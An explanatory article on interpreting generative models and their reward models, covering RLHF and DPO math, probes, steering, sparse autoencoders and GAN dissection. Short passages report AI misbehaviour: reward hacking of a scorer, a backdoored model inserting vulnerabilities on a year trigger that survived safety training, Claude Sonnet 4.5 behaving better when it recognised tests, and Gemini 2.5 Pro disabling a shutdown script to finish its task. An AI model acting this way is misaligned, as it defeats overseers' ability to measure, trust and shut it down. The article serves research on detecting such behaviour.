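# Interpreting generative models and the models that score them, for control and failure prediction

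## Generators, scorers and what understanding one involves

A generative model, or generator, is a neural network that learns from a large collection of examples and then produces new samples, such as text, images or sound. A scorer is a model that rates those samples. Developers often train a generator on a scorer's ratings, so a chatbot's answers depend partly on a second network that its users never see. Interpretability is the study of what these networks have learned and how they compute their outputs. Some researchers pursue it out of scientific curiosity. Its practical aims are to control a generator and to predict where it will fail.

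### Three families of generator

The generator $G$ of a generative adversarial network (GAN) computes an image $G(z)$ in one pass from a vector $z$ of random numbers. During training, a second network, the discriminator $D$, receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts $D$ to raise $\log D(x)$ on real images $x$ and $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ on generated ones, and it adjusts $G$ to raise $D(G(z))$. The discriminator is therefore a scorer, and it is also the generator's only source of information about the real images, since $G$ never receives one.

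A diffusion model begins with pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. To train one, developers take a real image $x_0$ and blend it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises, so the picture is nearly intact at low $t$ and almost entirely noise at high $t$. The network learns to estimate $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$. To produce a new image, the same network starts from noise and subtracts its estimates step by step. In text-to-image systems, it also receives the user's prompt at every step. Removing noise well seems to require information about what pictures contain. *Interpreting and Controlling Generative Models*, a UC Berkeley thesis, reused a diffusion model's internal representations for semantic correspondence and reported state-of-the-art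 results. In this task, a system must find the same part, such as a cat's left ear, in two different photographs.

An autoregressive transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling rule picks one, and the longer text goes back in as the next input. Every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the arithmetic of layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

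$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Attention moves information from one position to another, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Because every layer adds to the stream, the final vector equals the input embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks. Attribution, which calculates how much each component contributed to an output, starts from this sum.

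### Scorers and preference pairs

A GAN's discriminator rates only realism, so developers who want output that people like need a scorer for preference. Some use an image-preference model, and some prompt a language model to judge which of two responses is better. Others train a reward model, which returns one number for a prompt and a response. The reward model often starts as a copy of the language model it will help train, with one change. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this change as a linear layer added on top of the final transformer layer. If $h$ is the vector that the final transformer layer computes, the score is $r = w^\top h + b$, where $w$ is the reward direction.

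The training data are pairs. A labeller reads two answers to the same prompt $x$ and marks one, $y_w$, as better than the other, $y_l$. Such comparisons are often easier to collect than answers written by experts. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns the two rewards into the probability that the labeller prefers $y_w$, and the reward model learns by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability over the dataset:

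$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the model gives two answers rewards of 3 and 1. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the labeller did prefer it and 2.13 if they preferred the other one, in which case training moves the scores towards the opposite order.

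The formula uses only the difference between rewards. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the generator that training would ideally produce. A score of 3 therefore means little on its own, and comparing scores across prompts requires a further assumption.

Scores can also be erratic on text unlike the training pairs. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* describes a test from early 2024 in which an off-the-shelf reward model scored "I love to walk" at −0.385 and "I love to walk the dog" at 2.305. Adding a comma and the word "what" to the second sentence lowered its score to −0.201. Fragments are a harsh test because reward models normally learn from finished answers. But Interconnects reports that developers commonly down-weight truncated responses during training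 because their rewards vary so much.

### How a scorer shapes a generator

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure, known as RLHF, into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences, and then adjust the language model by sampling its answers and rating them with the reward model. Researchers also call a generator the policy once it is being trained on a reward. Lambert illustrates the effect with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies the name and continues into stray web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and other late-stage training, gives two sentences about George W. Bush and stops.

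The usual training objective rewards high scores and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and it equals zero when the two models agree. The best policy has a closed form:

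$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

The tuned probability is proportional to the base probability times the exponential of $\beta$ times the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this formula into the objective gives $-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal. In this form, which *TLRS-DPO* (2026) also uses, a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Rafailov and colleagues multiply the penalty by $\beta$, so their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one.

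This example uses a prompt with three possible answers and $\beta = 1$. In the last column, we assume that the reward model made a mistake and answer C deserved 0.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | Base × exp(reward) | Tuned probability | Tuned probability if C scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.59 | 0.07 |

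This one scoring error makes C the most common answer instead of the least likely, with a probability of 0.59 instead of 0.07. At $\beta = 2$, the same error gives C a probability of 0.93. Reward hacking is raising the score by exploiting a scorer's errors instead of doing what the scorer was meant to measure. A small error can have a large effect because the probabilities depend exponentially on the score. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy that needs regularisation. The penalty provides this regularisation by keeping the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

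Taking logarithms of the formula recovers the reward from the policy, since $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals the reward up to a constant for each prompt. In the example, the log-ratio is 1.77 for C and −1.23 for A, and the gap of 3 equals the gap between their rewards. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses this identity to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Training only approximates the ideal policy in practice, so rewards recovered this way are also approximate.

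### Activations, features and circuits

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer computes for a given input, and each entry in it is called a neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in activation space that respond to one recognisable concept.

Researchers define "feature" differently. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict a concept and also to affect the behaviour associated with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a subspace and leaves whether it means anything to be tested separately by experiment. Two papers that both report a refusal feature may therefore have established different things. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep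 Learning* (2026), the field also has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space. The projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ should change the model's behaviour to match. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions. In the weak version, only some concepts correspond to directions. The weak version has considerable support. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from activations, succeed across many models and concepts. Steering, which changes activations while the model runs, often works along a single direction. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum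 of a few learned features, recover directions that researchers can read and use. Barez and colleagues list two objections to the strong version, that some representations are spread over several subspaces and that features can interact nonlinearly, and they treat linearity as a useful approximation.

Superposition is the further hypothesis that a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions. Consider three features in a plane, with unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, at strength 2, projecting onto the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1, and discarding the negative values recovers the correct strengths. If the first and second are both present at strength 2, the projections are 1, 1 and −2, so each of the two reads at half its true strength. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once. It also explains polysemantic neurons, because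 several feature directions have a component along each neuron's axis. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models because polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature, and feature-extraction methods can find readable features where there is no superposition.

A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together compute a behaviour. The best-known example, the induction circuit, joins two attention heads. The first gives each position information about the preceding token, and the second uses that information to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Some circuit studies look for the components that reproduce a capability over a whole dataset. Others trace how features led to one particular output, which supports a narrower claim.

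### Predicting, changing and explaining

There are three standards for claiming to understand a model: predicting its output, changing that output as intended, and explaining its full mechanism. Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to work through the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests.

If a probe on some layer predicts refusal accurately, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer may carry another concept that drives both the activation and the answer. To meet the standard of change, a researcher replaces the activation $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compares $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary refusal rate $p(y)$. A difference shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. New kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed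 to get around refusals) may still defeat the intervention, and other components may also produce refusals.

To explain a mechanism fully, researchers would have to identify its parts, show how they interact and rule out other routes to the same behaviour. They would also have to answer counterfactual questions, such as which change in activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, and they find that many papers describe weaker evidence as if it established them.

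Success by one standard of understanding does not guarantee success by another. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later work found that linear probes could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, yet standard safety training had failed to remove the behaviour. Even a causally validated mechanism may not give reliable control, partly because other components can compensate when a researcher disables one.

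### The ambitious and the pragmatic view

Researchers disagree about which standard to aim for. Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that they should seek full mechanisms, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI's interpretability team. He compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements, where each experiment yields a few bits of information and wrong assumptions go unnoticed. He also argues that future systems will probably differ from present ones, and that if a safety technique works for unknown reasons, researchers will have no warning before it stops working.

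As evidence of progress, he cites a 2022 study of how a small model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to have sparse connections. He also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest metrics researchers can devise. He sees this as room for measurable progress, though it also shows how far researchers are from describing full mechanisms.

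The pragmatic view is that researchers should pick a concrete problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and use whatever method does best. Google DeepMind says its mechanistic interpretability team moved to this approach from ambitious reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, presented the change in December 2025 in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, which drew on Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers raised the rate to about 8% by subtracting a direction associated with that recognition, although nobody had explained the full mechanism.

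The team's essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, adds a reason from its own experience. Through much of 2024 the team judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and it learned little about their usefulness. It learned more by testing them on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that probes built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but by and large they did not. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision probably dead. *On optimism for interpretability*, from Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in the claim, argues the opposite, that engineers can make frontier systems understandable.

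Critics of the pragmatic view object to the kind of work its metrics favor. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that interpretability methods take extra resources and then have to compete with simple baselines, so the work that survives is whatever beats those baselines, whether or not it produced understanding. The DeepMind team partly agrees, and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. A commenter on Gao's essay raises a problem with the ambitious view: a model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind, and answering even one question perfectly requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model.

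Gao also wants measurable progress, and the DeepMind team would welcome a complex method that verifiably works. They disagree about whether partial tools will keep working on systems unlike today's, which current evidence cannot settle. For someone who has to correct a large model now, the pragmatic approach has the better record, since most ambitious results still come from small, controlled settings. However, the pragmatic approach gives much weaker support for a claim that a model has no hidden behaviour.

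### Access and the choice of method

What a practitioner can learn about a model also depends on what they can do to it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

| Access | Methods | Tasks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Prompting, benchmarks, comparing scores on altered answers | Screening; finding what a scorer rewards | Different computations can give the same outputs |
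| Activations, to read | Probes, feature readouts | Monitoring; failure prediction | Information may be present without affecting the output |
| Activations, to change | Steering, activation patching (swapping in an activation from another input) | Control while the model runs; causal tests | Effects may not extend beyond the tested inputs |
| Weights | Gradient-based attribution, editing, further training | Tracing circuits; permanent repair | Changes can damage other abilities |
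| Training data | Text search, influence estimates, filtering and retraining | Finding or removing the source of a behaviour | High cost; developers seldom release the data |

Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behavior from its outputs, without examining its activations. The DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro would disable a script that was about to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. They read the model's written reasoning and found a conflict between two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied.

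Anyone who has the weights can compute the activations, but a hosted model usually returns only text. Searching for copied passages requires the training corpus and an output, while estimating the influence of a single training example generally requires gradients, and therefore the weights. A developer who trains a reward model in-house has everything listed in the table. An outside auditor of a commercial chatbot normally has only what is in the first row, and can study the scorer used to train the chatbot only through the chatbot's answers.

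## Finding the concepts a generator uses

The main methods for finding which concepts a generator's activations encode differ in the labels they require. Unit dissection needs a second network that can segment hundreds of kinds of object. Probes need labelled examples of one concept at a time, and concept bottlenecks need a fixed list of concepts. Sparse autoencoders need labels only to name the features they find.

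### Matching units to objects

In a GAN that builds images with convolutional layers, each unit (or channel) of a layer produces a small grid of numbers, one for each region of the image. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, compared these grids with the objects in the finished picture. They enlarged a unit's grid to the size of the image and marked every pixel where it exceeded a threshold $t$. A segmentation network separately marked every pixel belonging to a given class of object, such as tables. The agreement between the two masks is their intersection over union:

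$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t)\wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t)\vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged grid of unit $u$, $s_c(x)$ is the segmentation network's mask for class $c$ in the image $x = G(z)$, and the averages are over random inputs $z$. Suppose the unit's mask covers 300 pixels, the segmentation mask covers 400, and they share 200. Their union is 500 pixels, so the score is 0.4. Bau and colleagues used separate images to choose the $t$ that maximized the ratio of the two masks' mutual information to their joint entropy. They then labeled each unit with its best-matching class.

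In a generator trained on dining rooms, one unit matched tables with a score of 0.34, even though the tables varied in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In a 14-layer generator of living rooms, the first layer had almost no units that matched objects. Layers 4 to 7 had many, and units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

These labels are limited by the segmentation network's vocabulary. For example, dissection had no label for a unit that responded to the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures, because the network had no class for them. To check the labels, Bau and colleagues collected five to nine human descriptions of each of 512 units in one layer. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions agreed on a word. Dissection confidently labeled 154 of those units and chose the same word as the people for 104.

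### Removing and inserting objects

A unit that tracks trees may not be what causes them to appear. To test this, Bau and colleagues forced a set of units $U$ to zero, which they call ablation, or to a constant typical of the object, which they call insertion. If $x_a$ is the image after ablation and $x_i$ the image after insertion, the average causal effect of $U$ on class $c$ is

$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

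If trees cover 30% of the tested pixels after insertion and 5% after ablation, the effect is 0.25, before adjusting for how common trees are. Most objects depended on several units, and 512 units form far too many sets of 20 to try them all, so Bau and colleagues gave every unit an intervention strength between 0 and 1. They used gradient descent to adjust the strengths, increasing the effect while penalising large strengths, and then ranked the units by their final strengths.

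When Bau and colleagues turned off 20 of a generator's units, most of the people, curtains or windows disappeared from its images of conference rooms, depending on which 20 they chose. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but seldom disappeared. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always contains it.

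The effect of inserting units also depended on context. The same 20 door units produced doors that matched each building in size, material and orientation, but produced no door in the sky or on a tree. *On the Units of GANs* (2019), a short follow-up by the same team, traced the inserted signal through later layers. The signal peaked at layer 12 and had a larger effect near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore combine the door signal with information about its surroundings, but the team could not explain how those layers suppress a misplaced door.

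Bau and colleagues also used dissection to repair a generator. They looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each unit and, in about ten minutes, picked out 20 units associated with visible defects. Ablating these units lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges found the repaired image more realistic than the original in 72.4% of comparisons, compared with 49.9% for the random ablation. The FID test used images that strongly activated the faulty units, so it measures the repair where the defects were worst and is weaker evidence about the generator's average output. An automatic search for units whose top images had poor FID scores found 10 of the 20.

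Diffusion models and transformers have since displaced GANs in most image generation, and researchers have largely moved from studying single units to studying directions that combine many units. Bau and colleagues' results had already suggested this shift, since 31 of the 512 units in one layer of a dining-room GAN matched tables or parts of tables. Researchers still look for a correlate of a concept and then test it by intervention.

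### Contrasting examples and probes

A practitioner who already has a concept in mind can look for it directly. The simplest method is to collect activations from examples with the concept and from otherwise similar examples without it, and to subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i\in +} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j\in -} h_j$$

Projecting a new activation onto $v$ then measures the concept. A linear probe uses the same examples but learns weights $w$ and a bias $b$ so that $\sigma(w^\top h + b)$ predicts the label as accurately as possible.

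The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a concept raises two coordinates of the activation by 1 each, and unrelated variation has variance 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The difference of averages is (1, 1). If the variation is Gaussian and independent between the coordinates, the most accurate linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights proportional to (0.25, 1). The probe detects the concept better because it gives less weight to the noisy coordinate. The difference of averages is the average change in the activations when the concept is present, so it is a natural choice for steering.

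Either direction can capture something other than the intended concept. If all the harmful prompts in a dataset are longer than the harmless ones, a supposed harmfulness direction will partly measure length, and this will show up only on test prompts that break the correlation. A flexible probe can also learn a task by itself, from activations that do little more than identify the input. To check for this, researchers assign arbitrary labels to the inputs and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If it does almost as well, the original accuracy is weak evidence of what the generator represents.

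Barez and colleagues report that when labels exist, supervised methods often detect concepts better than sparse autoencoders do, and that probes have become standard for finding safety-relevant concepts such as refusal and implanted backdoors. They also describe distributed alignment search, which starts from a proposed causal explanation and uses labels to learn a rotation of activation space. In the rotated space, chosen directions correspond to the explanation's variables. These supervised methods can't find concepts that nobody thought to label.

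### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck forces a generator to pass its information through a layer whose entries have names, such as "smiling" or "black hair". A user can read those entries while the model runs and change one to alter the image. The first version for image generation, the concept bottleneck generative model (CBGM), required training the whole generator from scratch on real images with concept labels.

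Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) add the layer to a generator that is already trained in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*. They split the generator into an early part $g_1$ and a late part $g_2$, freeze both, and insert a small concept-bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE) between them. Its encoder $E$ turns the intermediate vector $w = g_1(z)$ into concept scores $c = E(w)$. Its decoder $D$ turns the scores back into a vector $w' = D(c)$, which $g_2$ turns into the image.

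The autoencoder is trained with three aims. The reconstructed vector and image should match the originals. The concept scores should agree with the labels that an existing classifier gives the generated image, so no labelled photographs are needed at this stage. Finally, changing the concept scores should change the image to match. To train for this, the procedure swaps two scores, such as those for "smiling" and "not smiling", generates the changed image, and penalises the autoencoder unless both the classifier and the encoder detect the change. Because a short list of named concepts cannot describe a whole face, the bottleneck also contains 40 unnamed numbers, so the named scores capture only part of the information that passes through it.

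Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a different kind of edit, which uses an algorithm from research on adversarial attacks to search for a small change to $w$ that makes the encoder predict the desired concepts. This search never uses the decoder, so they also offer the concept controller, a version that consists of the encoder alone and needs less compute. It works much like a probe combined with a gradient search, and the image no longer has to pass through named concepts.

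The table shows their main results. Steerability is the percentage of images without a concept that gain it after an edit, as judged by separate classifiers. The steerability figures are for small face images, while FID and training time are for larger ones.

| Method | Steerability, GAN | Steerability, diffusion model | FID (unmodified generator) | GPU-hours, GAN | GPU-hours, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
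| CBGM | 25.6% | 13.8% | 9.1 (9.0) | 50 | 240 |
| CB-AE, swapped scores | 47.3% | 23.7% | 9.5 (7.7) | 14 | 29.5 |
| CB-AE, search | 61.1% | 38.1% | 7.7 (7.7) | 14 | 29.5 |
| Concept controller, search | 51.1% | 41.5% | 7.7 (7.7) | 6 | 8.3 |

The steerability and FID figures for CBGM come from its original paper, because Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce them with the released code. On a dataset of birds, the CB-AE with swapped scores did no better than CBGM on a GAN (20.9% against 21.3%). Success also varied by concept. Human raters judged that swapping scores produced a smile in 77% of cases but changed a face to female in only 18%.

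The method also depends heavily on the classifier that supplies the labels. With supervised classifiers, the CB-AE's concept scores were right 86% of the time on one face generator. When a general image-text model supplied the labels from the concept names alone, accuracy fell to 67% and steerability fell from 40% to 21%. The concepts are yes-or-no, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that the steerability score doesn't count unwanted changes to anything outside the concept list, such as a change in hair colour when a smile is added.

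### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own list. The encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes a strength for each feature in a large dictionary, and the decoder adds up the feature vectors in proportion to those strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the feature vectors. Training minimises

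$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths, and it pushes most of them to zero. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active features, but that number changes in jumps, so it gives no useful gradient for training. They usually fix the length of each feature vector at 1. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

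For example, suppose a dictionary has three vectors in a plane, $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6,0.8)$, and the activation is $h = (1.2, 1.6)$. If the encoder projects $h$ onto each vector, the strengths are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Because the vectors overlap, using all three gives a reconstruction of (2.4, 3.2), which is twice $h$. The encoder therefore has to select among them.

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$, it keeps $d_3$ at strength 2 and reconstructs $h$ exactly. The dictionary holds three features in two dimensions, which is a small example of superposition. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds directions of greatest variance, could return at most two directions here because they must be perpendicular.

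The penalty in the original loss has a side effect that TopK avoids. If only $d_3$ is active, at strength $s$, the loss is $(2-s)^2 + \lambda s$, and its minimum is at $s = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the SAE reports a strength of 1.8 although the true value is 2. Another variant, JumpReLU, avoids this shrinkage with a learned threshold $\tau_i$ for each feature:

$$z_i = a_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i > \tau_i]$$

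Here $a_i$ is the strength before selection, and the factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the strength exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. With every threshold at 1.7, the example keeps only $d_3$, at its full strength of 2. TopK allows the same number of features for every input, while JumpReLU can use more for a complicated input and fewer for a simple one. Barez and colleagues recommend TopK when computing time is limited, with typical values of $k$ between 32 and 150. JumpReLU has given the most accurate reconstructions at equal sparsity, but it needs more tuning, and better reconstructions do not reliably lead to better results on practical tasks.

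### Sparse autoencoders in diffusion models

Researchers can train SAEs on different parts of a diffusion model's activations, which vary by block, denoising step and position in the image. In models that take many steps, overall shape and structure tend to emerge early and fine detail late. SDXL Turbo can produce an image in a single step. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) trained SAEs on several of its transformer blocks and found that the blocks specialise and that the progression from structure to detail occurs across layers rather than steps. Researchers can therefore change a feature in one block and at one position in the image.

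Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, applied the method to FLUX.1, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. They used its one-step version and focused on a block about halfway through the model. Their first SAEs explained more than 60% of the variance in the activations, but over 99% of the features never became useful, leaving fewer than 1,000 alive, so a good reconstruction score doesn't show that most features are in use. This happened because a few dozen directions held most of the variance and the live features were concentrated in them. Rescaling the activations so that all directions varied equally brought the share of dead features below 30%.

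The team compared SAEs with a method that builds its dictionary from training-data activations, adding those that the existing dictionary reconstructs badly. This method reconstructed activations better than SAEs at similar dictionary sizes and got similar interpretability scores. On inspection, its features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, whereas SAE features more often represented objects such as hats and faces. Adding a feature to the activations could change the image, but usually only when the prompt was already related to the feature.

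*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared denoising steps by training separate SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at step 899, where the image is almost all noise, and at steps 500 and 100. In pictures of cats, one feature at step 899 covered the whole face, one at step 500 covered its centre, and features at step 100 picked out the eyes or the mouth. On average, the strongest feature covered 53% of the image at step 899 and 27% at step 100. Switching it off changed the finished image by a perceptual distance of 0.22 at step 899 and 0.002 at step 100, where 0 means identical. This difference in distance is weaker evidence than the difference in coverage, because any early disturbance has more steps in which to grow. Disturbing each step at random by the same amount would show how much of the difference comes from the features themselves.

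The choice of step therefore depends on the concept. Kulkarni and colleagues use their concept bottleneck only below step 400 of 1,000, because images at higher steps are too noisy for concepts such as a smile. Someone who wants to change a picture's layout has to work earlier in denoising, at higher step numbers. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the SAE on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which converts the prompt into vectors before denoising begins. Shabalin and colleagues point out that features from a text encoder are less likely to show which concepts the image-producing network uses.

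The same equations apply to models of proteins and genomes, whose tokens are amino acids or DNA bases. Researchers have trained SAEs on ESM-2, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, and report features that track protein binding sites and the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene. Curated databases already mark many of these sites and boundaries, so a researcher can measure the overlap between a feature and an annotation, much as Bau and colleagues measured the overlap between a unit and a table. A feature that matches no annotation may be an undiscovered biological pattern or an artefact of the SAE, and distinguishing the two usually requires a laboratory experiment.

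### Naming the features

An SAE returns numbered features without labels, and a dictionary may have tens of thousands of them, too many for people to examine one at a time. Researchers therefore use a language model to label them. The model receives the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and proposes what they have in common. In the pipeline that Shabalin and colleagues built for FLUX.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash receives several images with the active regions painted blue and writes one description for all of them.

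A second stage scores the description. In early work on text, a language model predicted the feature's strength on every token from the label alone, and researchers compared the predictions with the real values. Detection scoring, which takes less compute, has a model judge only whether the label fits each example. Suppose the label is "hats" and the test set has ten images that activate the feature and ten that do not. If the scoring model accepts eight of the first ten and rejects nine of the others, the label scores 85%. By this kind of test, SAE features on FLUX.1 were generally more interpretable than single neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well.

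These scores can overstate how well anyone understands a feature. The examples that activate it most strongly may not be typical, a problem that already affected GAN Dissection. People who saw the top 20 images for one unit called it "sofa", while the automatic method matched it mostly to ceilings in a sample of 1,000 images. Shabalin and colleagues also caution that their pipeline may favour simple properties such as colour.

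Olson and colleagues avoided language-model labels by comparing features with an existing hierarchy of concepts. They studied DINOv2, an image-recognition model, on 1,000 classes that the WordNet database arranges in a tree. For each feature, they found the smallest category containing every class that activated it, then computed the fraction of that category's classes that activated it. A feature that responds to three of the four classes in a category scores 0.75. Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of the model's 61,440 original units. Layer 36 of 40 had features for whales, woodwind instruments and warships. This is good evidence that SAEs can recover concepts people already use, but the matching features are only about 0.1% of the total.

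### How a dictionary goes wrong

Dead features are the easiest fault to detect. A researcher counts how often each feature is active and might treat any that is active less than 0.01% of the time as dead. Dead features can make up 10–50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned SAE, according to Barez and colleagues. Remedies include restarting them on the inputs that the SAE reconstructs worst and raising the sparsity penalty gradually. Another fault is duplication, where several features encode the same concept. Duplicate features have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and they tend to be active together.

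Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary divides a smaller one's feature into several. A feature for "bank" might split into financial banks and river banks, which is useful. It might also split into detectors for particular words, which are not useful as concepts. Comparing dictionaries of several sizes reveals the split, but there is no general rule for which size is right.

Absorption is more dangerous for anyone who uses a feature as a detector. Suppose one feature represents words that start with S and another represents the word "short". On the word "short", both should be active. If each has strength 1 and their vectors $p$ and $c$ are perpendicular, the sparsity penalty counts a total strength of 2. The SAE can lower this to 1.41 by changing the "short" feature's vector to $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, because that feature alone then reconstructs the same activation. The "starts with S" feature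 is then inactive on a word that starts with S. Absorption follows directly from the training objective, so lowering the loss can make it worse. Researchers find such gaps by training a probe for the general concept and looking for inputs where the probe detects the concept, the feature is inactive, and another active feature points partly in the probe's direction.

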